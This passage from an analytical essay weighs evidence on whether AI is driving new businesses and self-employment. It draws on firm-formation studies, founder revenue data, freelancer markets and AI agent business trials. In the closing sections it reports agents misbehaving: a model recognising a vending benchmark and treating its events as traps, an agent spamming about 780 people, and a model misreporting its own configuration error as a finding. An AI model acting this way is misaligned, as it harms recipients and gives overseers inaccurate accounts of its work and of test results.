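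Gallacher replies that this isn't a fair test. AI and remote work both suit jobs done on a computer, so the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be ones people can do from home, and controlling for remote work removes much of what the study is meant to measure. Because of this overlap, the figures can't rule out AI as a cause, but they also can't separate its contribution from that of remote work.

Timing is a better reason to doubt that remote work is the cause. Remote work spread in 2020, but the gap between sectors became lasting only in 2024. A remote-work explanation has to account for the four-year delay. One possibility is that some people went independent when employers called staff back to the office.

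A weak market for office jobs could also explain the timing of the rise. A chart in Palagashvili's Senate testimony shows job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaking in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and then declining. Analysts and programmers who couldn't find a job might have registered as freelancers in the same sectors where AI is most useful. Bena and colleagues found no sign that shrinking employers had pushed out the founders in their sample, but those founders were mostly in innovative start-ups rather than freelancing.

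The other American studies only partly address remote work. Gupta and colleagues found that controlling for it made little difference to their results on staff cuts at existing start-ups, but they didn't test whether it explained why new ones appeared. Bena and colleagues found that exposed industries were not simply recovering from heavy closures during the pandemic. That doesn't rule out remote work, because an industry can suit remote work without having had many closures.

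### Evidence from China

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compare neighbourhoods instead of industries, which avoids some of these problems. They divided China into about 166,000 cells of roughly five square kilometres and assigned 12.8 million companies registered between 2021 and 2024 to them. About 10,200 cells had at least one AI patent filed between 2010 and 2019, which they took as a sign that people there knew enough about AI to use the new tools early.

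After ChatGPT's release, each of these cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. Over two years, that comes to about 410,000 extra firms across 10,200 cells, or 6.0% of all firms registered in the country. Because the comparison is within cities, a city's own policies or economic growth can't explain the difference. The increase consisted entirely of small firms, which Cai and colleagues define by registered capital, while the number of new large firms fell. Retail and business services gained the most new firms, and construction and manufacturing changed little or fell slightly.

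OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but Cai and colleagues say that developers and professionals reached it through proxies and foreign accounts within weeks, and that Baidu, Alibaba and others soon released their own versions.

The end of China's strict pandemic controls in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, may instead explain the rise. Neighbourhoods with AI patents tend to be busy business districts, which may have recovered faster than quiet ones nearby. Cai and colleagues partly rule this out by repeating the analysis with non-AI patents. Neighbourhoods with patents in other fields saw no comparable surge, although many must also have been busy districts that benefited from reopening.

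The 6.0% estimate is sensitive to a few neighbourhoods with very high counts of new firms. When Cai and colleagues limited the influence of these counts, the effect fell from 5.0 extra firms per quarter to between 2.5 and 3.7, which would be 3% to 4.4% of national registrations. The calculation also assumes that AI created no firms in the other 94% of cells, which biases the estimate downward. It is biased upward by the assumption that nobody registered in a technology district instead of a neighbouring one.

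The study is also limited as evidence about self-employment, because Cai and colleagues left out "individual industrial and commercial households", the legal form that China's small traders typically use. The firms they studied are small companies with about two executives each on average, so the data could easily miss someone who began selling alone with the help of AI.

### What happened to jobs

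If AI were the main reason that new owners don't plan to hire, applications with planned wages should have fallen most in the sectors most exposed to AI. Gallacher estimates that they fell by about 28% between October 2022 and March 2026 in a sector with average exposure, and takes the national decline as a hint that new firms are leaner and rely on AI. But the fall was smaller in more exposed sectors, by about 11 points for each unit of exposure. AI might be drawing so many founders into those sectors that it hides the effect on each founder's hiring plans.

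Founders' answers also suggest that AI isn't the main reason. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports on a survey by Gusto, a payroll software company, of 1,051 people who started a business in 2025. Those who didn't plan to add staff ranked AI low among their reasons, and more of them mentioned uncertain customer demand.

New firms in exposed industries seem to employ more people in total than before. In government data on employment and pay, Bena and colleagues found that employment at firms less than about two years old rose 7.4% more in exposed industries, and average pay about 5% more. Employment at older firms did not change significantly. They conclude that the increase in the number of firms outweighed the decrease in their size.

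However, their main estimates, 20% more firms and 25% fewer employees in each, imply that employment would fall by 10%. The discrepancy probably arises because the 25% comes from the innovative companies on Crunchbase, whereas the employment figures cover all kinds of new firms, most of which presumably shrank much less. If so, AI has increased the number of new employers without turning most of them into one-person firms.

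Gupta and colleagues are less optimistic about jobs. At start-ups that already existed when ChatGPT came out, staff numbers fell by about 8% where AI could do every task and by 3.1% at the median level of exposure. The decline came mostly from people leaving rather than from slower hiring, and was mainly among junior staff. Jobs at new start-ups roughly made up for these losses, so the estimated change in total start-up employment in exposed markets was −0.5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

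About the same number of people were therefore working in slightly more companies. This lowered the ratio of employees to owners, as it would have to fall for claim (c), that most people will live from their own business, to come true, but the change was small. The average start-up in exposed markets became about 4% smaller, which is less than half an employee for a company of 11.

Gupta and colleagues also checked what the departing staff did next. Many took jobs that paid less but were less exposed to AI, and they were no more likely than before to found a company. This is some evidence against Srinivas's advice to laid-off workers. But the study relies on LinkedIn profiles, so it may miss people who freelanced for a while without announcing it.

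### How many extra businesses there are

AI has probably caused some of the rise in new firms since 2024. Studies from two countries, using different measures of exposure to AI, all suggest this, and the timing is hard to explain by remote work alone. It is much harder to say how many businesses AI has added, because difference-in-differences estimates show how much faster exposed industries grew than others, not how much AI increased the total.

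The gap in growth between industries more and less exposed to AI can understate or overstate AI's effect on the total number of new firms. If AI also helps builders write quotes and chase invoices, some of construction's growth is due to AI, and subtracting it understates the effect. If a new consultant would otherwise have opened a café, exposed industries gain a firm and the others lose one, so the gap grows by two firms although the total hasn't changed. Davis asked Palagashvili whether the growth she found amounted to a material boost in self-employment, and she agreed that her study doesn't show that.

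Gusto avoided this problem by asking founders in a survey what they would have done without AI. In *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026), it estimates that about 174,000 businesses launched in 2025 "very likely would not have existed without AI".

Gusto doesn't explain the calculation, but it seems to have multiplied a share from its survey by the national number of business applications. According to Terrazas, 60% of the founders surveyed had used AI to launch their business, and 3% of all founders said they likely wouldn't have started without it. About 3.1% of the 5.62 million applications filed in 2025 is 174,000.

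The whole estimate therefore depends on about 33 people. If Gusto had drawn its 1,051 founders at random, chance alone would put the true figure anywhere between roughly 115,000 and 235,000. There are also larger uncertainties that no formula captures:

- If Gusto surveyed people who were actually in business, and only half of applicants get that far, the estimate falls to 87,000.
- The survey may not be representative. If Gusto recruited founders mainly from among its payroll customers, people who work alone are probably underrepresented.
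- People aren't good at judging what they would have done otherwise. Half of the founders said AI had made starting up significantly faster or cheaper, and some of them might have given up without it. Others may give AI too much credit.
- A survey of new founders leaves out owners whom AI has put out of business, so the net gain is smaller.

The estimate is only good enough to show the order of magnitude, probably tens or hundreds of thousands of businesses a year, not millions. In the same survey, about 11% of men and 6% of women said that without AI they would have started on a smaller scale or not at all, but this broader category includes people who would have become owners anyway.

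The table gives similar rough calculations for the other studies. It counts every extra application as one person earning a full-time living, which is far too generous, and compares the total with the roughly 162 million working Americans.

| Basis for the estimate | Extra businesses or applications a year | Share of people in work |
|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues' 3.8%, applied to half of all applications | 103,000 | 0.06% |
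| Gusto's survey | 174,000 | 0.11% |
| Professional services growing faster than construction, in Gallacher's data | 245,000 | 0.15% |
| Bena and colleagues' 20%, applied to half of all applications | 468,000 | 0.29% |

Even the highest of these would be modest next to the 15.7 million Americans who already work mainly for themselves, and many of the extra businesses will be sidelines or will close. This hardly matters for claim (a), that more people start businesses, because any real increase is enough. Claim (b) is that more people make their main living from a business. If an extra 174,000 owners a year all stayed in business and lived on the proceeds, the self-employed share of workers would rise by about one percentage point in a decade.

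For claim (c) to come true, the US would need about 65 million more owners. At Gusto's rate, with no closures, that would take around 375 years. The rate may well rise, since AI is improving quickly and Gallacher's gap was still growing in the latest data. It would have to rise roughly tenfold, and stay at that level, for most Americans to become owners within one working lifetime.

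## What new solo businesses earn and how long they last

Those calculations assume that no business closes and that every new owner makes a full-time living. Premise 4 assumes only that enough of the new businesses last and pay better than a job. Before AI, a large share of new businesses closed within a few years, and the typical owner earned less than a comparable employee.

### How long they last

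The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics follows new private-sector workplaces from the year they open. About a fifth close within a year, half within five years and roughly two-thirds within ten. But these figures cover only workplaces with employees, whose owners had enough money or customers to hire people.

Solo businesses come and go faster than businesses with employees. In *Nonemployer Start-up Puzzle* (2009), Zoltan Acs, Brian Headd and Hezekiah Agwara found that about 35% of US solo businesses in a typical year were new, nearly three times the share among businesses with employees. The number of solo businesses was growing by only a few percent a year, so around three in ten must also have disappeared each year.

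Closures make a big difference to the estimate from Gusto's survey, in which AI adds 174,000 owners a year.

| If the extra businesses close | Extra owners after ten years | Share of people in work |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.74 million | 1.1% |
| As often as employer businesses | About 1 million | 0.6% |
| As often as solo businesses | About 560,000 | 0.3% |

In the last row, the total has almost stopped growing by the tenth year because nearly as many owners close their businesses as start one. Self-employment can keep rising at that closure rate only if the number of people starting businesses each year also rises.

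AI might help businesses last longer. The designer who pays $90,000 a year for support has $10,000 left if a bad year cuts her revenue to $100,000. If she used $15,000 worth of software instead, she would have $85,000 left and could wait for business to recover. But a business that costs little to start is also easy to abandon, and the start-ups that cloud computing made possible failed more often. Applications began their latest climb only in late 2024, so most of the businesses behind it are too young for anyone to know how long they will last.

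### What owners earned before AI

In 2019, the Census Bureau counted 27.1 million solo businesses with total receipts of about $1.3 trillion, an average of just under $50,000. A small number of large ones pulled up that average, and roughly two-thirds took in less than $25,000 before expenses. Many were sidelines, though, so the figures don't show what people earn when they give up a job to run a business.

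Barton Hamilton's *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000) compared the earnings of business owners and employees, using survey data on American men from the 1980s. After ten years in business, the median owner earned 35% less than he could have expected after ten years in the same job. Owners started on less and their earnings grew more slowly. Only a minority at the top earned more than they would have as employees. Hamilton found little sign that weaker workers were more likely to go into business, and concluded that most owners accepted lower earnings in return for being their own boss.

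The true gap between what owners earn and what they could earn in a job is probably smaller, because owners underreport their income in surveys. Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley compared reported incomes with household spending in *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms?* (2014), and estimated that the self-employed understate their income by about a quarter. An owner who reports $65,000 after leaving out a quarter of his income earned about $87,000. If he could have earned $100,000 in a job, the gap falls from 35% to 13%.

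Hamilton's median also combines two very different groups. In *Smart and Illicit* (2017), Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein separated owners who had incorporated from those who hadn't. Incorporated owners earned more per hour than comparable employees, while unincorporated owners earned less. The incorporated owners had scored higher on aptitude tests as teenagers and had earned more as employees before they went into business. They were also more likely to have broken rules when young, which is why the title includes "illicit".

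People tend to incorporate when they expect profits worth protecting. Incorporating doesn't itself make a business profitable, so a struggling freelancer would gain little from it. The number of incorporated business owners has grown modestly, but that growth is a better sign than the boom in business applications for claim (b), that more people make their main living from a business.

### A falling middle and a rising top

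More recent evidence on solo founders comes mainly from Stripe, which earns fees on online payments and runs Atlas, a service that registers companies for founders. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that the median solo company founded through Atlas in 2025 took in 23% less revenue in its first six months than the median one from 2024. Revenue at the top tenth rose 19%.

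Founders at the top tenth took in about 34 times as much as the median founder "four years ago" (which could mean 2021 or 2022) and 61 times as much in 2025. In 2025 alone, the amount taken in rose 19% at the top tenth and fell 23% at the median, which multiplied the ratio by about 1.55. The ratio was therefore roughly 39 in 2024, and most of the widening happened in 2025. If the median founder took in $1,000 in 2024, a founder at the top tenth took in about $39,000. A year later, the figures were $770 and about $47,000. Carey gives only ratios and percentages, so the actual sums could be much higher or lower.

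Stripe also found that the number of one-person businesses with annual revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and 2025, to several thousand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The number with revenue above $10 million nearly tripled.

Both findings can be true because one is a median and the other counts only the most successful founders. Suppose 1,000 people start alone in one year and 10 of them reach $1 million. If 2,000 start the next year and 20 reach it, the number of big successes has doubled, but a founder's chance of being one is still 1%. If many of the extra 1,000 have weak ideas or little time, the median falls.

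The growth in high earners may not come only from growth in the number of solo owners, since Tedeschi and colleagues say that the share reaching high incomes is rising too. But Carey reports that the number earning over $100,000 a year has grown by a third since 2022. Business applications from people unlikely to hire also grew by about a third. This rough comparison suggests that new applicants' chance of earning $100,000 has not improved much, especially since inflation has made that income easier to reach.

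The fall in the median is less certain than the growth at the top. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, reports in *Atlas Year* that the median start-up among all those formed through Atlas in 2025 took in 39% more in six months than its 2024 counterpart. Solo founders account for so many Atlas companies that, for the solo median to fall while the overall median rose, companies with several founders would have had to do extremely well. The two calculations may cover different companies, for example if Collison's includes only those formed early enough in 2025 to have six months of sales when he wrote.

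Stripe sells to solo founders, so it benefits when more people want to become one, and Carey's article ends by advertising Atlas. That is a reason to discount the success stories, but it makes the 23% fall more credible, because Stripe had no obvious reason to publicise it.

Carey uses "solo" to mean a founder without co-founders, who may well have employees. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) gives a median of 399 days from incorporation to a solo founder's first hire, compared with 480 days for teams. Many of the companies in these figures are therefore future employers. Tedeschi and colleagues say that Stripe can't tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up, so the count of millionaires must depend on some other way of identifying solo businesses.

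### Where the difference comes from

Carey compared the top tenth of solo companies founded in 2022 and 2023 with those in the middle. The most revealing difference was in how many customers came back. Nearly 30% of a top company's first customers returned the following month, against 8% at a company in the middle. An owner who loses 92% of her customers in a month has to replace almost all her income, and AI that builds the product faster does little to solve that problem.

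Top founders also sold into ten countries in their first month, compared with three for the median founder, and were about twice as likely to sell a product that depends on AI. After two years, the median revenue of founders who sold to other businesses was more than four times that of founders who sold to consumers. Carey included only companies with at least two years of revenue data, so these comparisons leave out businesses that closed sooner. Some founders who closed in their first year presumably had the same habits as the top founders, so copying those habits may not keep a business open.

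Working alone seems to become a disadvantage as a company grows. Solo companies took in more than teams at first, but by the end of the second year, the top tenth of teams took in 53% more than the top tenth of solo founders. Outside funding doesn't explain the difference, which persists among companies without investors and nearly vanishes only at the 99th percentile.

*I analyzed 5,079 Stripe-verified startups*, a post on the Indie Hackers forum, reports median revenue of $169 a month. A quarter of the companies took in more than about $800, and a tenth took in more than $10,000. A typical full-time American employee earns around $5,200 a month, so well under a quarter of these founders could match that, even before expenses. The sample may consist of founders who chose to share their figures, and many may still have jobs, so it can't replace official data. But its top tenth starts at 59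 times the median, which is close to the ratio in Stripe's data.

The post's findings on AI products also differ from Carey's. AI products were the largest category, at nearly a quarter of the companies, but their median revenue was only $156 a month, compared with $1,170 for online marketplaces. Carey's AI companies date from 2022 and 2023, when there were far fewer AI companies. Perhaps selling AI paid well for people who started early and pays less now that so many others do it.

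### Whether AI advice raises profits

A field experiment can show whether AI made founders more successful. Company records can't, because capable people may both use AI more and earn more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer business questions over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers compared the two groups' revenues and profits over five months.

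On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. According to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5%. Small-business income varies so much from month to month that a trial of this size could easily miss such a small gain.

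The 2024 working paper suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The journal version instead finds no important difference in what owners asked or what the assistant told them, and attributes the gap to which suggestions they acted on. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, an owner who gets five ideas and picks the wrong one may be worse off than if she had none. A shopkeeper with thin margins might be advised to cut prices, improve her displays and chase unpaid bills. If she only cuts prices, she could lose money even though the advice as a whole was reasonable.

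Ide and Talamàs predicted the opposite, that AI advice would help the least knowledgeable most. But in their model, AI solves well-defined problems. A business owner gets a list of plausible suggestions and has to judge which to follow, and the owners who most need advice may be the least able to do that.

Otis and colleagues tested a 2023 model, and today's models have more knowledge and can carry out tasks as well as suggest them. Better suggestions would reduce the damage from choosing badly, and a stronger model might prompt the shopkeeper for profit margins before mentioning prices. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that equal access to AI will produce equal benefits. It also fits the Stripe figures, in which the top businesses pulled away from those in the middle as AI tools improved and spread, although the trial involved existing businesses in Kenya and Stripe's founders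 mostly sell online.

### The companies in the headlines

According to a New York Times article quoted by Techdirt, Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. Medvi took in $401 million in 2025, its first full year, and the Times said it was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. The newspaper saw financial records to verify revenue and profits, so the sales appear to be real. The $1.8 billion was a sales projection, not a valuation, and no investor had ever put a price on the company.

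AI wrote Medvi's software and website, made its advertisements and answered its customers. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance (Buntz, 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*). Medvi also paid contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. It had only two full-time staff, Gallagher and his brother, because most of the people who did the work were employed by other companies. Factories that began hiring through staffing agencies also had work done by people they didn't employ. Not every business could operate like Medvi, because some would still have to employ the pharmacists.

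Six weeks before the profile appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned Medvi in a letter that its marketing falsely implied that the agency had approved its drugs. Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms, many under the names of doctors who did not appear to exist. Medvi blamed outside marketers and said that the website in the FDA's letter belonged to one of them, although the letter was addressed to Medvi. A class action also accuses the company of benefiting from illegal spam. The Times later conceded in an editor's note, quoted in Dupré's *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*, that it should have mentioned the legal and regulatory trouble.

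Medvi is good evidence that two people can now sell on an enormous scale, but not that such a business will last. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the $401 million depended on misleading advertisements. Medvi's prospects also depend on rules that let pharmacies make their own versions of patented drugs, and the FDA has been tightening those rules since shortages of the originals ended.

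Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, reports that Maor Shlomo built Base44, an app-building service, alone in four months. He had previously spent seven years building a venture-funded company of more than 100 people, so he knew a good deal about finding customers. Base44 had a handful of employees when the website company Wix bought it for about $80 million in 2025.

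Less famous founders are closer to what most people could expect. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Wall Street Journal, describes three of them:

- Claire Vo, a technology executive, used ChatGPT to write an app for managing product documents while she still had her job. She hired an engineer after nine months and now expects a profit of at least $1 million this year. She gives much of the credit to her contacts and reputation in the industry.
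- Troy Johnston runs an app that helps people use their credit-card benefits. It makes about $3,000 a month, is still growing, and has no employees. He worries that others could copy it just as easily.
- Samir Ahmad left Verizon after almost 20 years to start a coaching and consulting business, with AI as what he called his chief of staff. The business wound down within months, and he now works full-time for a utility company.

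All three started a business, so they count towards claim (a). Vo clearly makes a living from hers, but she also employs people. Johnston's $36,000 a year is a useful income, though well below typical full-time pay. Ahmad is an employee again. A journalist chose these three people, so they can't show how common each outcome is, but the spread of outcomes looks much like Stripe's.

Ben Broca is the only employee of Polsia, which he launched in December 2025 to sell AI that runs one-person businesses. The AI is supposed to build a customer's product, run the marketing and work on the business every night, then email the owner a report. In March 2026 Broca put Polsia's run rate at $4.5 million, a figure that *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports with some scepticism. By July he had 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year, according to The Currency's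 *The rise of million-dollar companies with just one employee*.

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and these figures are Broca's own. In *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, he tells Warner that about half of customers leave in the first month. If 1,000 new customers each pay $50 a month, they add $600,000 to the run rate. But if half leave after one payment and the rest stay for the year, they will pay $325,000 in total. Polsia's run rate also includes one-off purchases such as web addresses.

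Broca also has outside help. He told Garfinkle that a law firm and a company that runs the infrastructure for his agents serve as his "virtual team". He has also raised $30 million from investors, which helped when he was losing money on many customers because their requests used so much of Anthropic's Claude. A founder living on savings couldn't have absorbed those losses for long. He has since switched to free Chinese models.

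Polsia's customers are a better test of premise 4 than Polsia is, because they are ordinary people trying to make money from businesses that AI runs for them. When Warner said that few of their companies seemed to be earning much, Broca didn't dispute it. He replied that most online shops aren't profitable, that three companies he built in 2025 had earned nothing, and that his customers had only just started.

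## Whether AI will take over the entrepreneur's own work

Polsia's customers are betting that AI can run a business for them. But if AI could run any business well, their competitors and potential buyers could rent it too. Premise 5 holds only if founders keep their advantage as AI improves and everyone has it. For that to happen, AI would have to become able to replace a founder's staff but not the founder.

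An owner's work has roughly six parts: spotting an opportunity, making the product, selling it, handling administration, deciding what to do when the outcome is uncertain, and bearing the financial and legal risk. By late 2026, AI could do much of the administration and make many products made of text, images or code. It was much worse at finding customers, and the owner still bore the risk.

### Ideas, products and paperwork

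AI seems to help people come up with better business ideas. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, describes an experiment in which outside evaluators rated business ideas developed with AI above those developed without it.

The ideas also become more alike. The review cites a study by Cheng and Gao of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where founders announce new products. After ChatGPT's release, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%. The number of distinctive launches may not have fallen, if total launches rose by a little over half. But a founder who asks AI for an idea is likely to get one similar to what other founders get.

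AI can do more of the work of making some products than others. Maor Shlomo built the software platform Base44 alone in four months, but a caterer still has to cook.

Administration is easier to hand over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and organises a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. At that level, AI can save an owner a lot of time, but she would be unwise to let it file her taxes without reading the return first.

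### Freelancers who sell what AI can do

Freelance writers, translators and programmers are already self-employed, and they sell the kind of work AI does best. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). They used difference-in-differences to compare occupations that ChatGPT affected heavily with less affected ones. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

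Better freelancers don't seem to have been safer. According to Wilkins's *Freelancers Are Getting Ruined by AI*, a freelancer lost a further 0.5% of her jobs and 1.7% of her monthly income for every 1% more she had earned in the past. These figures can't apply to large differences between freelancers, because someone who had earned 60% more than a colleague would then have lost her entire income. The review also notes that the effects on high-quality workers weren't always statistically significant. A good record probably gave little protection, but it's less clear that it made the losses worse.

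In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted the jobs that clients advertised on a large freelancing platform. Advertisements for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21% relative to those for more manual work. Advertisements for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared.

These declines are much larger than the fall in earnings on Upwork. Part of the reason may be that some freelancers gave up, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes in its summary of this research. If a fifth of the work disappears and almost a fifth of the freelancers leave, those who stay each get nearly as much work as before. Average earnings can therefore fall only slightly even when far fewer people make a living this way.

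AI has reduced demand for some freelance skills and increased it for others. For *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted job posts on a freelancing platform into 116 groups of skills. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. But demand for beginners fell even where AI made freelancers more useful, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will help people with little experience to work for themselves.

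These studies cover the period soon after ChatGPT's release, when the models were far weaker. More recent work explains changes in prices and skills better than it measures lost income. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those who did also expected it to shrink their market. They mostly reconciled the two by expecting it to replace other people. According to the study, this is unlikely to last, because once clients use the same tools, they will base the price on the shorter working time.

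Suppose a copywriter charges $400 for a web page that takes her eight hours, or $50 an hour. If AI cuts the work to two hours and the price stays the same, she makes $200 an hour. But a client who knows how long the job now takes may offer only $100. She would then be back to $50 an hour and need four times as many orders to earn what she did before. Since the page now takes only two hours, the client may also decide to have an employee write it with the same tool instead of hiring her.

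A freelancer could respond by learning to do something harder. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) finds that freelancers use AI to explore new skills but have no credible way to show clients that they have them. A polished sample used to be evidence of skill, but now AI could have produced it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) warns of a downward spiral in which falling prices leave freelancers less time to learn, so they depend more on AI and their work loses more of its value.

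Freelancers on online marketplaces are probably the easiest to replace with AI, because these marketplaces specialise in short jobs for strangers, where a client loses little by switching. A bookkeeper who has known a client for ten years is harder to replace, partly because the client doesn't want to check the books himself.

### AI shopkeepers

Freelancers usually do part of a business's work, but several experiments have tested whether AI can do all of it. Anthropic runs the best-known experiment, a small shop in its offices, with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The shop lost money in its first phase.

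Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models and better tools. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and check prices in a web browser. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which was less successful. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds. It refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. If that is right, an owner can't rely on one copy of a model to catch another copy's mistakes.

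Humans still had to stock the shelves, deliver the goods and rescue the agents from awkward situations with customers. Claudius also did not have to look for buyers, since its customers worked in the building and many enjoyed trying to trick it.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

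Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. The best model earned roughly a quarter of that. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may well not be steady. The human figure is also for a strong strategy, a higher standard than the typical shopkeeper meets.

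A stronger model doesn't always score higher. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Some of that caution might disappear in a real shop, so the simulation may understate what the model can do.

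### Finding customers

Tests with real money avoid this problem, and they also require the AI to find willing buyers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue. One collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on a technology forum and sent them so much spam that a recipient complained publicly. Almost all of the models chose to stay idle for most of the three days, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

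The agents used about $2,800 worth of AI, or $400 each. An agent running all month at that rate would cost about $4,000, not far below the pay of a typical full-time American employee. AI prices are falling quickly, but at the time an agent could easily have cost its owner more than it brought in.

The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which had three leading models each devise and run five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The agents could advertise, but they couldn't send unsolicited messages or get help from humans. They had to sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

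| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first largely because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. Fable's businesses lost more on average but were the only ones to attract more than one buyer. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

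Three days is far too short to judge a business, and most human founders with no reputation would also lose money in their first 77 hours. The ban on unsolicited messages also ruled out a common way to find a first client. The results are still informative, because the agents could set up a website and a way to take payments for every business, once a large part of the work of starting one, but made only 12 sales in total.

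Andon Labs' physical shop in San Francisco, managed by an AI agent called Luna, doesn't seem to have solved the problem either. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local reporter's visit, describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

AI does better once a buyer and a seller have met. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's staff. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent replied enthusiastically. But Anthropic had set up the marketplace, so neither agent had to find a stranger and earn their trust.

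AI could also become very good at attracting buyers without making it easier for the average new business to sell. If a thousand agents become twice as good at advertising the same product, they mostly take customers from one another and bid up the price of advertisements.

### Deciding when nobody knows the odds

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A shopkeeper can insure against fire because insurers know how often shops burn down, but she can't insure against opening the wrong kind of shop. Knight argued that profit is the reward for making decisions under uncertainty and bearing the consequences.

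An owner has to decide which tasks are worth doing. It is hard to test whether AI makes these decisions well, because most tests specify the task. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in three well-known tests of office work are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would an employee's. In the October 2026 round, the best models met 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", because someone has to find and fix the rest. AI did better on clearly defined work, and Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts.

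GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgment in a trial experiment. It capped the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An owner who made the same mistake might get no orders because her checkout page was broken and conclude that nobody wanted her product.

The models are improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, which Hong (2026) covers in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. But none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. They tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is a serious fault in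 anyone who has to decide whether a product is good enough to sell.

Research differs from running a business, so these scores don't measure entrepreneurial ability. But they do suggest that judgment will be among the last parts of office work that AI takes over, and that this may happen before long.

### Risk and the law

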